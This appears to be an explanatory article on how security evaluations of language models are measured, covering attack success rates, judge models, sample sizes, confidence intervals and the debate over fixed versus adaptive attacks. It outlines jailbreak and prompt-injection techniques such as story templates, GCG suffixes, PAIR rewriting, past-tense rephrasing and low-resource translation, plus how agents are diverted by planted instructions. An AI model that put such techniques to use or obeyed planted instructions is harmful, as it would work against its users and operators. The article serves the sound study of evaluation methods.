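# Reproducibility and realism of security evaluations of language models

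## What a security evaluation of a language model measures

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud or weapons, and companies now connect them to email, web browsers and code. A security evaluation tests how well a model resists misuse, or how well it does a security job such as finding flaws in software. The result is usually a percentage. An evaluation is reproducible if somebody else can get the same percentage, and realistic if that percentage holds for real attacks on real services.

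### Two kinds of study

Some studies test how well a model resists attack. The attack may be a jailbreak, in which a user's input gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It may also be a prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user. Other studies treat the model as a security tool and measure how well it finds vulnerabilities in code or detects phishing and hate speech. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences of 2023 and 2024, and found them split roughly evenly between the two kinds of study.

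A detection study tests a model on items for which the researchers already have the right answer. Suppose a model checks 100 pieces of code, 20 of which have a flaw. It flags 25, and 15 of those are flawed. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall, the share of flaws caught, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, is 0.67. Nobody attacks the model in such a test, so a 60% here is not comparable to a 60% in a jailbreak study. Limits on input length also affect the score. Evertz and colleagues found that about 49% of vulnerable functions are longer than 512 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A detector with that common limit sees only part of nearly half the flawed functions.

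### Fifty requests, thirty successes

Studies of resistance mostly report an attack success rate (ASR). In a hypothetical study, a team writes 50 requests that a model should refuse. It inserts each request into the same wording, which presents it as part of a story, and sends the result to a commercial model over the internet. The team collects one response per request. A second language model reads each response and classifies the attack as a success or a failure. It classifies 30 attacks as successes, so the team reports an ASR of 60%.

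The 50 requests form a synthetic dataset: researchers wrote them or had a model generate them, instead of collecting them from real use. The 60% therefore describes only the requests the team chose to include. If the team had drawn its requests from the logs of a live service, the figure would describe how often the model complies with the harmful requests people actually make. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a case where comparing success rates between kinds of harm makes sense, because the mix of requests comes from users and not from a researcher's list. Even a random sample of 50 requests would also leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

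The fixed wording is a prompt template into which the team inserts each request unchanged. With a single template, 60% is the success rate of that one wording. If the team had instead built a separate attack for each request, or tried twenty templates and counted a request as a success if any of them worked, the figure would describe an attacker with time to look for wording that works. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also changes the attack in response to the particular model or defence it faces. Evertz and colleagues warn that minor changes of phrasing can produce drastically different outputs, and that different phrasings suit different models.

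The invented team did not test its requests without the template, so some of its 30 successes might have happened anyway. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and one of their judges counted 12 successes. If the invented model behaved the same way, the template would have added only 18 successes. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) build this control into a test for the industry consortium MLCommons. They send each "seed prompt" plain, then in its attacked form, and report the difference. Across eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the eight gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, which an ASR alone would not have shown.

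The 60% also depends on the model. The team used a hosted model, which outsiders can reach only through its provider's service and which the provider can change or withdraw. One product name may cover several snapshots, or dated versions, so the 60% applies to whichever snapshot the provider was running at the time. If the team had used an open-weight model, anyone could have downloaded its parameters, stored them and run the same model again. The team would still have had to record the quantisation, because people often store parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory, and this can change a model's behaviour. Settings also affect the result, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's. A consumer product may also put filters around the model.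 Maple and colleagues expect such products to resist attacks better than the bare model, so the 60% may overstate an attacker's success against the product.

The response budget is the number of responses an attack may take from the target model for one request. A larger budget gives the same attack more chances to succeed. The team took one response per request, so its budget was one.

The last choice is the judge, which is the rule, classifier, model or person that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Maple and colleagues describe three standards in published work. A study may count a success when the model does not explicitly refuse, when it makes a substantive attempt to answer, or when the response fulfils the harmful purpose of the request. Under the loosest standard, the invented 60% means only that 30 responses contained no explicit refusal. The choice of judge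 can change the ASR greatly. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tried them on three small models, two from 2023 and one from 2025. The ASR was 96.0% with a judge that looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

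With this many choices, the name of an attack and a percentage convey little. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak attacks and defences, also criticises papers for testing nominally the same attack with different settings, budgets and judges.

### A rate over requests, not over responses

Written out, the usual attack success rate is:

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of requests, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge passes at least one response to request i and 0 otherwise. For the invented study this gives 30 ÷ 50. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term misleading because the fraction counts the attacker's goals that were met, not the attacks that worked.

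A rate over single responses is another quantity:

Response-level rate = successful responses ÷ all responses

The ASR and the response-level success rate are equal when the team draws one response per request. If the team instead draws ten responses for each of the 50 requests, and 30 requests again produce at least one success, the ASR is still 60%. The response-level rate is 6% (30 of 500) if each of those 30 requests produced exactly one success, and 60% (300 of 500) if all ten of their responses succeeded. The ASR is therefore the same for a model that almost always refuses and for one that always complies with 30 of the 50 requests.

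Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of at least one success in K tries as 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is each response's independent chance of success. A 1% chance per response becomes about 60% over 90 tries. An attacker who can retry freely cares about the ASR over many tries, whereas a provider estimating how many harmful responses a given volume of attacks will produce needs the response-level rate. The 18.65% from the MLCommons test is a response-level rate, so it isn't comparable to an ASR that allowed ten tries.

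Prompt injection adds a further ambiguity because an attack can partly succeed. Suppose the model is an agent, a system that takes actions such as sending email. Planted instructions distract it from the user's task in 30 of 50 trials, but it does what the attacker wanted in only 5 of those. The ASR is 60% if every distraction counts as a success, or 10% if the agent must do what the attacker wanted. Maple and colleagues credit WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, with reporting the two rates separately.

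### Getting the figure again, and trusting it elsewhere

A reproduction runs the same test with the same materials and the same model. To reproduce the invented study, a second team would need the exact text of the 50 requests and the template, the model snapshot, the date of access, the model's settings, and the same judge, including its version and instructions. If the provider has retired the snapshot, nobody can reproduce the study. There may also be a legal obstacle. Maple and colleagues left hosted models out of their first release partly because the providers' terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing.

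In a replication, researchers study the same question again with new data, a new implementation or another model version. Suppose the second team writes 50 requests of its own and gets 26 successes, or 52%. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judges agreement between studies against the uncertainty in their measurements. By that standard, 52% agrees with the first team's 60%, because chance alone can easily produce a difference of four successes between samples of 50. Whether the replication succeeds also depends on what the first team claimed. A second result of 35% would contradict a claim that the model fails six times in ten, but it could still be consistent with a claim that the template weakens the model's refusals, provided the model complies far less often without the template.

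Some fields use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, swapped its definitions of the two in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). The National Academies use "reproducibility" only for recomputing a result from the original data and code. Taken strictly, that would cover recounting the 30 successes from saved responses but not sending the requests again, which creates new data. ACM now defines reproducibility as a different team obtaining the result with the same setup and the original authors' materials, which fits language models better. Maple and colleagues report that they could not always "reproduce" the published success rates of attacks they adopted, which they attribute partly to differing definitions of success and partly to newer models. By ACM's definitions those were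 failed replications, and they do not show that the original counts were wrong.

Ecological validity is the degree to which test results hold in real use and under real attack. The term comes from psychology. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace it to Egon Brunswik, who used it for the correlation between a sensory cue and an object in the environment. Later writers applied it to any experiment that resembles the "real world". Holleman and colleagues object that this usage is too vague to be useful, and argue that researchers should always name the particular setting they care about. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of tests for people with schizophrenia, distinguishes a test's resemblance to everyday demands, which is a matter of judgement, from its ability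 to predict everyday behaviour, which has to be shown with evidence.

For the invented study, the setting might be one bank's chatbot, and the attackers might be operational attackers, who attack or misuse a live system for their own purposes. The 60% success rate would apply to them if their requests were about as hard to get answered as the team's 50, they used the same template or something equally effective, and they faced the same model snapshot with no extra filters. Their rate could be higher if they kept retrying, or far lower if the bank blocked accounts after three refusals. Measuring their actual success rate would require records of attacks on the chatbot.

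Detection studies face the same problem in another form. The detector described earlier caught 75% of flaws and raised a false alarm on 10 of the 80 sound pieces of code. If it were run on 10,000 pieces from a working codebase, only 100 of them flawed, and its error rates stayed the same, it would find 75 flaws and raise more than 1,200 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 60% to about 6% because flaws are rarer in the codebase than in the test.

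A study can have any one of these three properties without the other two. Suppose the team had used a stored open-weight model and fixed the randomness. Another team with the same software and hardware could get the same 30 successes years later. The success rate on fresh requests might still be 20%, if the first team had kept mainly requests on which its template worked. Perhaps no real attacker has ever used the template's wording, either.

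Replication can also occur without reproducibility or realism. If the original model snapshot is no longer available and the original requests were never published, nobody can reproduce the first study. Five teams, each using its own requests and choice of model, might still all find that the template works about 60% of the time. The finding would then have replicated, but it would be of no use to a bank whose filter blocks the template.

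If a provider counts the jailbreak attempts against its own service during one week in March, and how many of them worked, the resulting success rate is at least as realistic for that service and week as any laboratory figure. But the result is hard to reproduce if the provider has changed the model by April and cannot share the logs because they contain customers' conversations. A rival with different users may also find a quite different rate when it counts the attempts against its own service.

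## Three views of what published results are worth

Researchers disagree about what a figure like the invented team's 60% is worth. Some think the measurements are too weak to support the claims based on them. Others think the results are sound enough if everyone tests under the same settings, and they build shared tools to make that easier. A third group objects to any fixed test, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. They disagree partly because people use the same percentage to support two different kinds of claim.

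### "This can happen" and "this happens at rate p"

Suppose one of the invented team's 30 successes is a complete and accurate set of instructions for a fraud. That response proves that the model can produce such instructions, because an existence claim needs only one confirmed example. The proof would hold even if the team had tested only that request, or if the model had refused the other 49.

"The template works on 60% of harmful requests" is a claim about a rate. To support it, the team has to say which harmful requests it means, show that the 50 it tested represent them, state how many tries the attacker gets, and know how often its judge is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that one success reveals a vulnerability but does not show how reliably the attack works or what resources the attacker needs.

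Existence claims still depend on the judge. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless response in 100 as a success, and an attacker draws 100 responses to the same request, the judge will mark at least one as a success about 63% of the time even if the model never complies. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, warn of this effect and recommend that researchers read the apparent successes themselves, especially for attacks that draw many responses. This takes little work for an existence claim, which needs only one genuine success, but few teams can do it for a rate measured over thousands of responses.

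Claims about defences are harder to support than either. "This defence works" usually means that attacks on it fail, which no number of failed attacks can prove, since one confirmed success would refute it. In a baseline run by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, complied with none of 50 harmful requests in their original wording. When the researchers asked for 100 responses to each request, the same judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the responses were incoherent or off-topic, so half may be too high. Even so, the initial result of zero was weak evidence that the model would keep refusing.

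### Measurements too weak for the claims

Beyer and colleagues find faults at every stage of a typical jailbreak study. The common datasets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often test on a subset of as few as 40, frequently without documenting how they chose it. A later team cannot compare its result with the published one, so it has to rerun all the earlier methods on its own subset. The prompts also vary little and are mostly short single messages in English. Beyer and colleagues think this lack of variety helps explain why simple tricks, such as rephrasing a request in the past tense, get past models that refuse the standard wording.

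Small technical choices also affect results. Beyer and colleagues tested one open-weight model with one attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to append to a request. Changes that a careful researcher might make without reporting them shifted the attack success rate by 14 percentage points.

A test can also accidentally overstate a model's robustness. Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here", which is harder if the model normally opens its answers another way. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a defence trained against GCG. It held up fairly well against other attacks that aimed at the same opening words, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

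Results also depend on the judge. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that the gap between their verdicts varied with the attack and the model, by as much as 25% for particular attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and points to their different definitions of success, a cause of disagreement that better engineering would not remove.

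More prompts and more careful engineering would fix many of these faults. But Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates may not be comparable even if both teams measured them perfectly.

They explain it with a clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to standard care, and after three years 65% of the first group are alive, compared with 40% of the second. The claim that more of the treated patients survived is descriptive, and nobody can dispute it. The claim that the same would hold for patients outside the trial is inferential, and it needs at least a test of whether chance could explain the difference. The claim that the treatment is better is evaluative, and it depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure of "better", given side effects and perhaps cost. A paper that reports an ASR of 65% for its new jailbreak and 40% for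 an old one, and concludes that the new one is superior, is making an evaluative claim based on a descriptive one.

Suppose the trial had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care. Adding patients would not make that comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak papers often make the equivalent mistake. Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, and 31% for GCG. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG got only one response. Even a small chance of success per response adds up over that many tries, so the extra responses alone might produce such a gap.

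Chouldechova and colleagues also tested simply repeating a request. They sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times, in its original wording and at a high temperature, and got an attack success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model. The researchers acknowledge that these two figures aren't strictly comparable either, because they come from different judges. Still, the figures make it doubtful that the more elaborate attacks added much.

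To prevent such comparisons, Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to say exactly what a rate is an estimate of. In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants and is able to do. They define a *probabilistic* threat model as M = (s, 𝒟, C), in which:

- s is the success criterion. It equals 1 if a response to a given request truly counts as undesirable behaviour and 0 if it does not, as an infallible expert would decide.
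- 𝒟 is the distribution of attackers' goals, meaning which harmful requests they make and how often they make each one.
- C is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources, knowledge and access to the model.

These, together with a rule for combining several tries into one result, determine α, the probability that the attack succeeds on a request drawn from 𝒟. Nobody can observe α directly, so the invented team estimates it, using its 50 requests in place of 𝒟 and its judge in place of s.

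Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two ASRs. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires the two values of α to be quantities that it makes sense to compare for the claim in question. Comparing best-of-392 success with one-shot success fails this condition. The second is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to measure its own α accurately. A study can fail this condition if its requests are poorly chosen. In one published set, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten "political activities" requests would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if a model answered it, so answering the other nine is not clearly a failure.

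A study can also fail because of its judge. The rate it should expect to report is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Suppose that α is 50% for two models, and that the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On model A it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly passes 16% of failures, which gives an expected ASR of 46%. On model B the figures are 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. Model B looks much less safe, and the whole difference comes from the judge. A larger dataset would only measure the false gap more precisely.

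*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) applies similar reasoning to attacks with adjustable settings. Across two families of attack and three models, the share of prompts on which at least one tested setting succeeded was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share for the best single setting. A paper that reports only the best setting's success rate is correct about that setting but understates what an attacker who can change settings could achieve.

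### Match the settings and share the tools

The makers of the common benchmarks started from many of the same complaints, and concluded that if papers disagree because they use different judges, response lengths and settings, those things should be standardized. The makers of HarmBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, found that success rates fell as models wrote longer responses, so they called for a standard response length. JailbreakBench, from the same year, went further by keeping a public store of attack prompts and running every test with standard settings. Its makers also compared six candidate judges with human verdicts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains why the benchmark was needed. Researchers had never released many of the prompts behind published attacks, and some of the public websites that collected jailbreaks had gone offline. On this view,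 the main problem with a published percentage is that other researchers can't reproduce it, and shared prompts and standards can fix that.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates the reimplementation of published jailbreak attacks. One language model reads a paper and writes a specification of the attack, a second turns it into code, and a third checks the code against the specification line by line. The system then runs the attack on the paper's dataset and model, using the same judge where feasible. For 30 attacks, the success rates it measured differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, with almost no overall tendency to be higher or lower. Where the system's rates were well below the published ones, Fang and colleagues mostly blame details that the papers leave implicit, such as when to retry and how to format the prompt. Published code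 helped mainly by supplying such details.

Fresh implementations produce rates close to the published ones, which suggests that the published rates are not largely the result of careless measurement. But a test that copies the original judge also copies its mistakes, so a lenient judge would inflate both rates. Fang and colleagues partly address this in a separate exercise, in which they run all 30 attacks against ten models with one dataset and one judge. This removes differences between judges, though the single judge may still treat some models more harshly than others.

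Beyer and colleagues criticise small and imperfect tests, but they also give the fullest defence of them, in a section called "Alternative Views". Their first argument is that larger tests require too much computation for some researchers. With its usual settings, GCG runs the target model about 256,000 times for each prompt. Doubling the dataset doubles that computation, and university laboratories would be the ones to drop out. A small set also lets researchers discard a bad idea in days. Fifty prompts are enough to show a large effect, such as an attack that takes a model from refusing almost everything to refusing almost nothing. Careful selection can make a small sample more informative. Polo and colleagues (2024) found that 100 well-chosen questions could reliably approximate a model's score on MMLU, an examination-style benchmark with more than 15,000 questions.

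The section makes a similar case for imperfect judges. Language is ambiguous, and no rule for what counts as harmful will cover every case. Researchers can keep refining their definitions and judges, as they have been doing. Anyone who insists on an objective measure before trusting any result may be asking for something that does not exist.

Beyer and colleagues then argue from the history of machine learning that a field can advance despite flawed metrics. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) found that improvements in model design developed on one dataset often held up on different data. Image generators improved rapidly, although critics have long complained that the standard scores for them are biased and disagree with human perception. New attacks and defences for language models also keep appearing.

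The argument works if a metric ranks methods correctly often enough for its errors to average out over many papers. That is doubtful for jailbreaks, because the errors can consistently favour one method. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rephrases requests with one that hides them in nested science fiction. Rephrasing led by 32 percentage points on one model, but trailed by 50 when the researchers limited both attacks to five responses and reduced the number of parallel searches that rephrasing could run. The history is also selective, because nobody was trying to defeat the image generators. The closest precedent involving an opponent is the effort to protect image classifiers from deliberately altered pictures. Beyer and colleagues themselves partly blame misleading evaluations for a decade of slow progress in that field.

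### A fixed test cannot stand for an attacker

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from that precedent. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, altered to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers defined the problem precisely by limiting the alteration, for instance to 8/255 of each pixel's brightness range, and counting a wrong label as a successful attack. Because pixel values vary smoothly, a program could calculate which small changes would most mislead the classifier, and such programs found stronger attacks than people did. Despite these advantages, the problem remains largely unsolved.

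An attacker can type anything into a language model, so there is no natural limit within which to compare defences. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and a careless one would count asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence as an attack. Text comes in separate words, which makes gradient-based optimization much less effective than it is on the pixels of an image. Rando and colleagues report that people still found worse failures by hand than programs did. There is therefore no good reason to believe that a benchmark that runs automated attacks has found the worst case.

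Rando and colleagues also describe how an automated judge can distort a test of a defence. An attack that works on the target model may also work on the judge, so that a real success counts as a failure. A defence may also resemble the judge. In the extreme case, a developer could use the benchmark's judge as a filter and block every response it flags as harmful. The defence would then score perfectly, however many harmful responses the judge missed.

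Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the argument about attackers most directly in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The defender commits first, and the attacker then studies the defence and designs something to defeat it. Computer security has long assumed an attacker who knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance. Many defences for language models have instead been tested against a fixed list of prompts that worked on some earlier model. The defender may have seen those prompts, or even trained on them.

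In most of machine learning, an overfitted system is still useful on familiar cases. This is much less true in security, because the attacker chooses the cases. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. They conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust. It can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that result is worth something only if the testers tried hard to break it.

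This argument relies on very little measurement. Nasr and colleagues say their rates are not necessarily comparable from one defence to another, because they followed each original paper's test. That hardly matters for their purpose, because a working attack shows the weakness whether it succeeds 71% or 96% of the time. Rando and colleagues likewise see value in showing that somebody can manipulate a model into harmful output, even if nobody can say precisely how harmful the output is.

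Later work shows why it helps to separate whether attacks can succeed from how often they do. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that let few attacks through on a fixed test let through up to 50% of attacks adapted to them. The fixed test had 420 cases, while the adaptive test had only 40, drawn from a subset already known to be vulnerable. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases, and 50% is a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary ones. The results still show that attackers who adapt can break these defences.

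This position gives little help to somebody choosing between defences. Nasr and colleagues ask whether an attacker with large resources can break a defence, and deliberately leave aside how hard it is. If such an attacker can break every defence on the market, a bank that wants to buy one learns that none is sufficient, but not which is better. It would need to know how often each one fails against the attackers it expects, and what resources an attack requires. Those are rate claims, so the conditions of Chouldechova and colleagues apply to them in full. Nasr and colleagues concede part of this when they call detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

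### Where the views overlap

Several of these researchers belong to more than one camp. Tim Beyer, the first author of the critique of safety evaluations, is also the contact author for *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox with 12 attacks and a companion package of 13 judges. Correcting errors in earlier shared tools raised the ASR of an unchanged attack by up to 28%, which suggests that shared tools can also spread bugs. *AdversariaLLM* also acknowledges that few researchers have adopted earlier frameworks, which is a problem for anyone who expects such tools to standardize the field. Florian Tramèr helped create JailbreakBench and is an author of both *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* and *The Attacker Moves Second*.

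The three views agree most on claims that a bad behaviour exists. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comparisons of rates, but explicitly exempt tests meant to find examples of bad behaviour. The views start to differ when a paper ranks attacks or models, or declares a defence effective.

Shared tools partly meet the conditions for such rankings. If every attack gets the same number of tries and every paper counts success in the same way, the rates at least estimate similar quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues answer that a standard set-up "is not enough", because the judge's error rates can still differ between models or between attacks. Fang and colleagues partly concede the third group's point, warning that a single robustness score can hide large areas of weakness. One recent model in their tests resisted some attacks completely, but a different attack succeeded 94% of the time.

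Critics of fixed tests disagree about what should replace them. Nasr and colleagues want stronger adaptive attacks, including attacks by people. Rando and colleagues distinguish two goals for the research. A paper about real-world security can show a dangerous attack on an ill-defined problem, but they think a paper that aims at scientific understanding should study a narrow, formal problem on which researchers can measure progress. That recommendation is close to what the benchmark makers want, although a narrow problem may be very different from what a real attacker does.

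### Five points on which they part

Few of these researchers address every point directly, so some of the predictions below follow from their arguments and not from their words.

| Point | Measurements are too weak | Matched settings are enough | Fixed tests cannot stand for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size and origin | Small sets give uncertain rates. Larger sets of badly chosen requests give precise rates for the wrong thing. | Fifty to 100 well-chosen requests reveal large effects. Only small differences need more. | A published set of any size loses its value once defenders have prepared for it. |
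| Repetition on the same model | Rates move with settings that papers leave out. Where they do agree, they may share a judge's errors. | Rates return to within a few points once the code and settings match. | A fixed attack may give the same rate every time, which says little about the next attack. |
| Model updates | A new version may change both the true rate and the judge's errors, so old and new rates need fresh checks before anyone compares them. | Researchers can keep results current by running stored attacks on each new version. | Updates tend to stop published attacks. A falling rate on old attacks is weak evidence of safety. |
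| Realism of the attacks | A rate applies to real attackers only if the requests, tries and conditions resemble theirs. | A broad collection that keeps adding new attacks gives a useful picture of the threat. | Fixed wordings understate what a determined attacker can do. |
| Repeatable and realistic in one study | Possible, if researchers define the attackers they mean, sample their requests and check the judge. | Possible, with standard test conditions and a growing list of attacks. | Difficult, because a realistic attack changes with its target. Others can repeat the procedure more easily than the result. |

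## Whether small, purpose-written datasets support the conclusions drawn from them

Jailbreak studies often test a few hundred prompts or fewer, which Beyer and colleagues consider too few. A sample of that size can still support some conclusions, and elementary statistics is mostly enough to determine which.

### What 50 or 150 prompts can show

If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the observed success rate is 50%, but Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. If researchers drew many sets of 150 prompts from the same source and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the attack's success rate over every prompt the source could supply.

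The calculation uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which rules out any true rate that would make the observed count too surprising. At the lower bound, 75 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. At the upper bound, 75 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For s successes on n prompts:

lower bound = B(α/2; s, n − s + 1)

upper bound = B(1 − α/2; s + 1, n − s)

B(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a fraction q of its probability, and α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The hypothetical team's 30 successes on 50 prompts give an interval from 45% to 74%.

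Papers that report an interval usually use a simpler formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n). It depends on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations whose true rates they had set. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when an attack never succeeds, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters for 75 successes in 150, where the Wilson interval runs from 42.1% to 57.9%. Most evaluations have no error bars at all, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for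 such calculations.

Comparing two attacks takes far more prompts than measuring one. Suppose a new attack succeeds on 30 of 50 prompts and an older attack on 25 of another 50. The new attack's success rate is 10 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +29 points. If the attacks were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

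A team can work out in advance how many prompts it needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts a standard formula for the purpose. For two separate groups of prompts, with one response each, it reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For rates of 50% and 60% the answer is about 390 prompts per attack, or 780 in total. AdvBench, the best-known set, has 520. With 50 prompts per attack the power is only about 17%, so a team whose attack really was 10 points better would usually fail to show it. Halving the gap to 5 points raises the requirement to roughly 1,560 prompts per attack.

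Testing both attacks on the same prompts brings the numbers down. Some requests are hard to get answered whatever the attack, and others are easy. With separate groups, one attack may do better merely because its prompts were easier, which cannot happen if both attacks face the same ones. Miller writes the variance of the difference as

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) ÷ n

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger the more the attacks succeed and fail on the same prompts. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, about 190 shared prompts can do the work of 390 in each group. At a correlation of 0.8, about 80 are enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang (2025) that likewise found paired analysis several times more powerful. The gain costs nothing, provided the team keeps the result for each prompt and not just the totals.

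In 2024, OpenAI researchers claimed that o1, a model trained to reason before answering, was better than its rivals both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the underlying counts from a published chart. On 313 harmful prompts, o1 behaved correctly on 274 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 247, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). On 250 harmless prompts, o1 answered 232 and Claude 222, an inconclusive difference (p ≈ 0.12). The public datasets alone therefore could not support both claims, although Beyer and colleagues accept them because OpenAI also had larger internal datasets.

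However, their test treats the two models as if they had answered different prompts. If the models differed on only 20 of the 250 harmless prompts, with o1 right on 15 of those and Claude on five, the same lead of ten would be significant at the usual 5% level. If they differed on 40, it would not be. Determining whether the lead is significant requires the results for each prompt, but the chart shows only totals.

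Ranking many models on a few prompts is riskier still. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how consistently they picked out the rules and conditions in a prompt. No model had more than 22 usable prompts, and the top-ranked model had only three. Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts and recalculated the ranking. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, and the one above it kept its place in 86%. Each of the top two kept its place in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. This was not a security test, but tables of jailbreak results often rank models in the same way, by their average score on a few dozen prompts, so they may identify the worst model without establishing which is best.

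Claims about defences often rest on tests in which no attack succeeds. If an attack fails on all 100 test prompts, its true success rate could still be close to 3%, because an attack with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For n prompts with no successes, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. At a 3% rate, a bank that receives 10,000 such requests would see 300 successes. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 prompts with no successes, and only one of the 12 datasets that Beyer and colleagues list has that many harmful prompts.

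### Near-duplicates

All of these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, so that the result on one gives no hint of the result on another. If a dataset contains ten rewordings of the same request, a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others, and the ten together provide little more information than one. Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

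Here m is the number of prompts in each group of similar prompts, and r is the correlation between results within a group. If 500 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they count as 500 ÷ 5.5, or about 91 independent prompts. For an attack that succeeds half the time, the margin of error grows from 4 percentage points to 10. If the correlation were 1, the 500 prompts would count as 50.

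This problem is acute in AdvBench. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) used a language model to represent the meaning of each request as a list of numbers, then scored the similarity of every pair, with 1 as the maximum. More than 45% of the requests had a similarity of at least 0.95 to another request, and 11% had an almost exact match. For comparison, Golchin and Wetter also tested an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the threshold for duplicates lowered to 0.85, nearly 94% of the mathematics problems were unique, compared with about 11% of the AdvBench requests. Keeping one request from each group with a similarity above 0.9 left only 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests.

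That doesn't make 207 the effective sample size. The formula needs the correlation between results, and similar wording does not determine it. An attack such as GCG may succeed on one request and fail on its twin. Another attack may treat a whole topic alike, so that even the 207 survivors are far from independent. Researchers can avoid guessing by estimating the correlation from their own results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for this. To the usual squared standard error they add

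(1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

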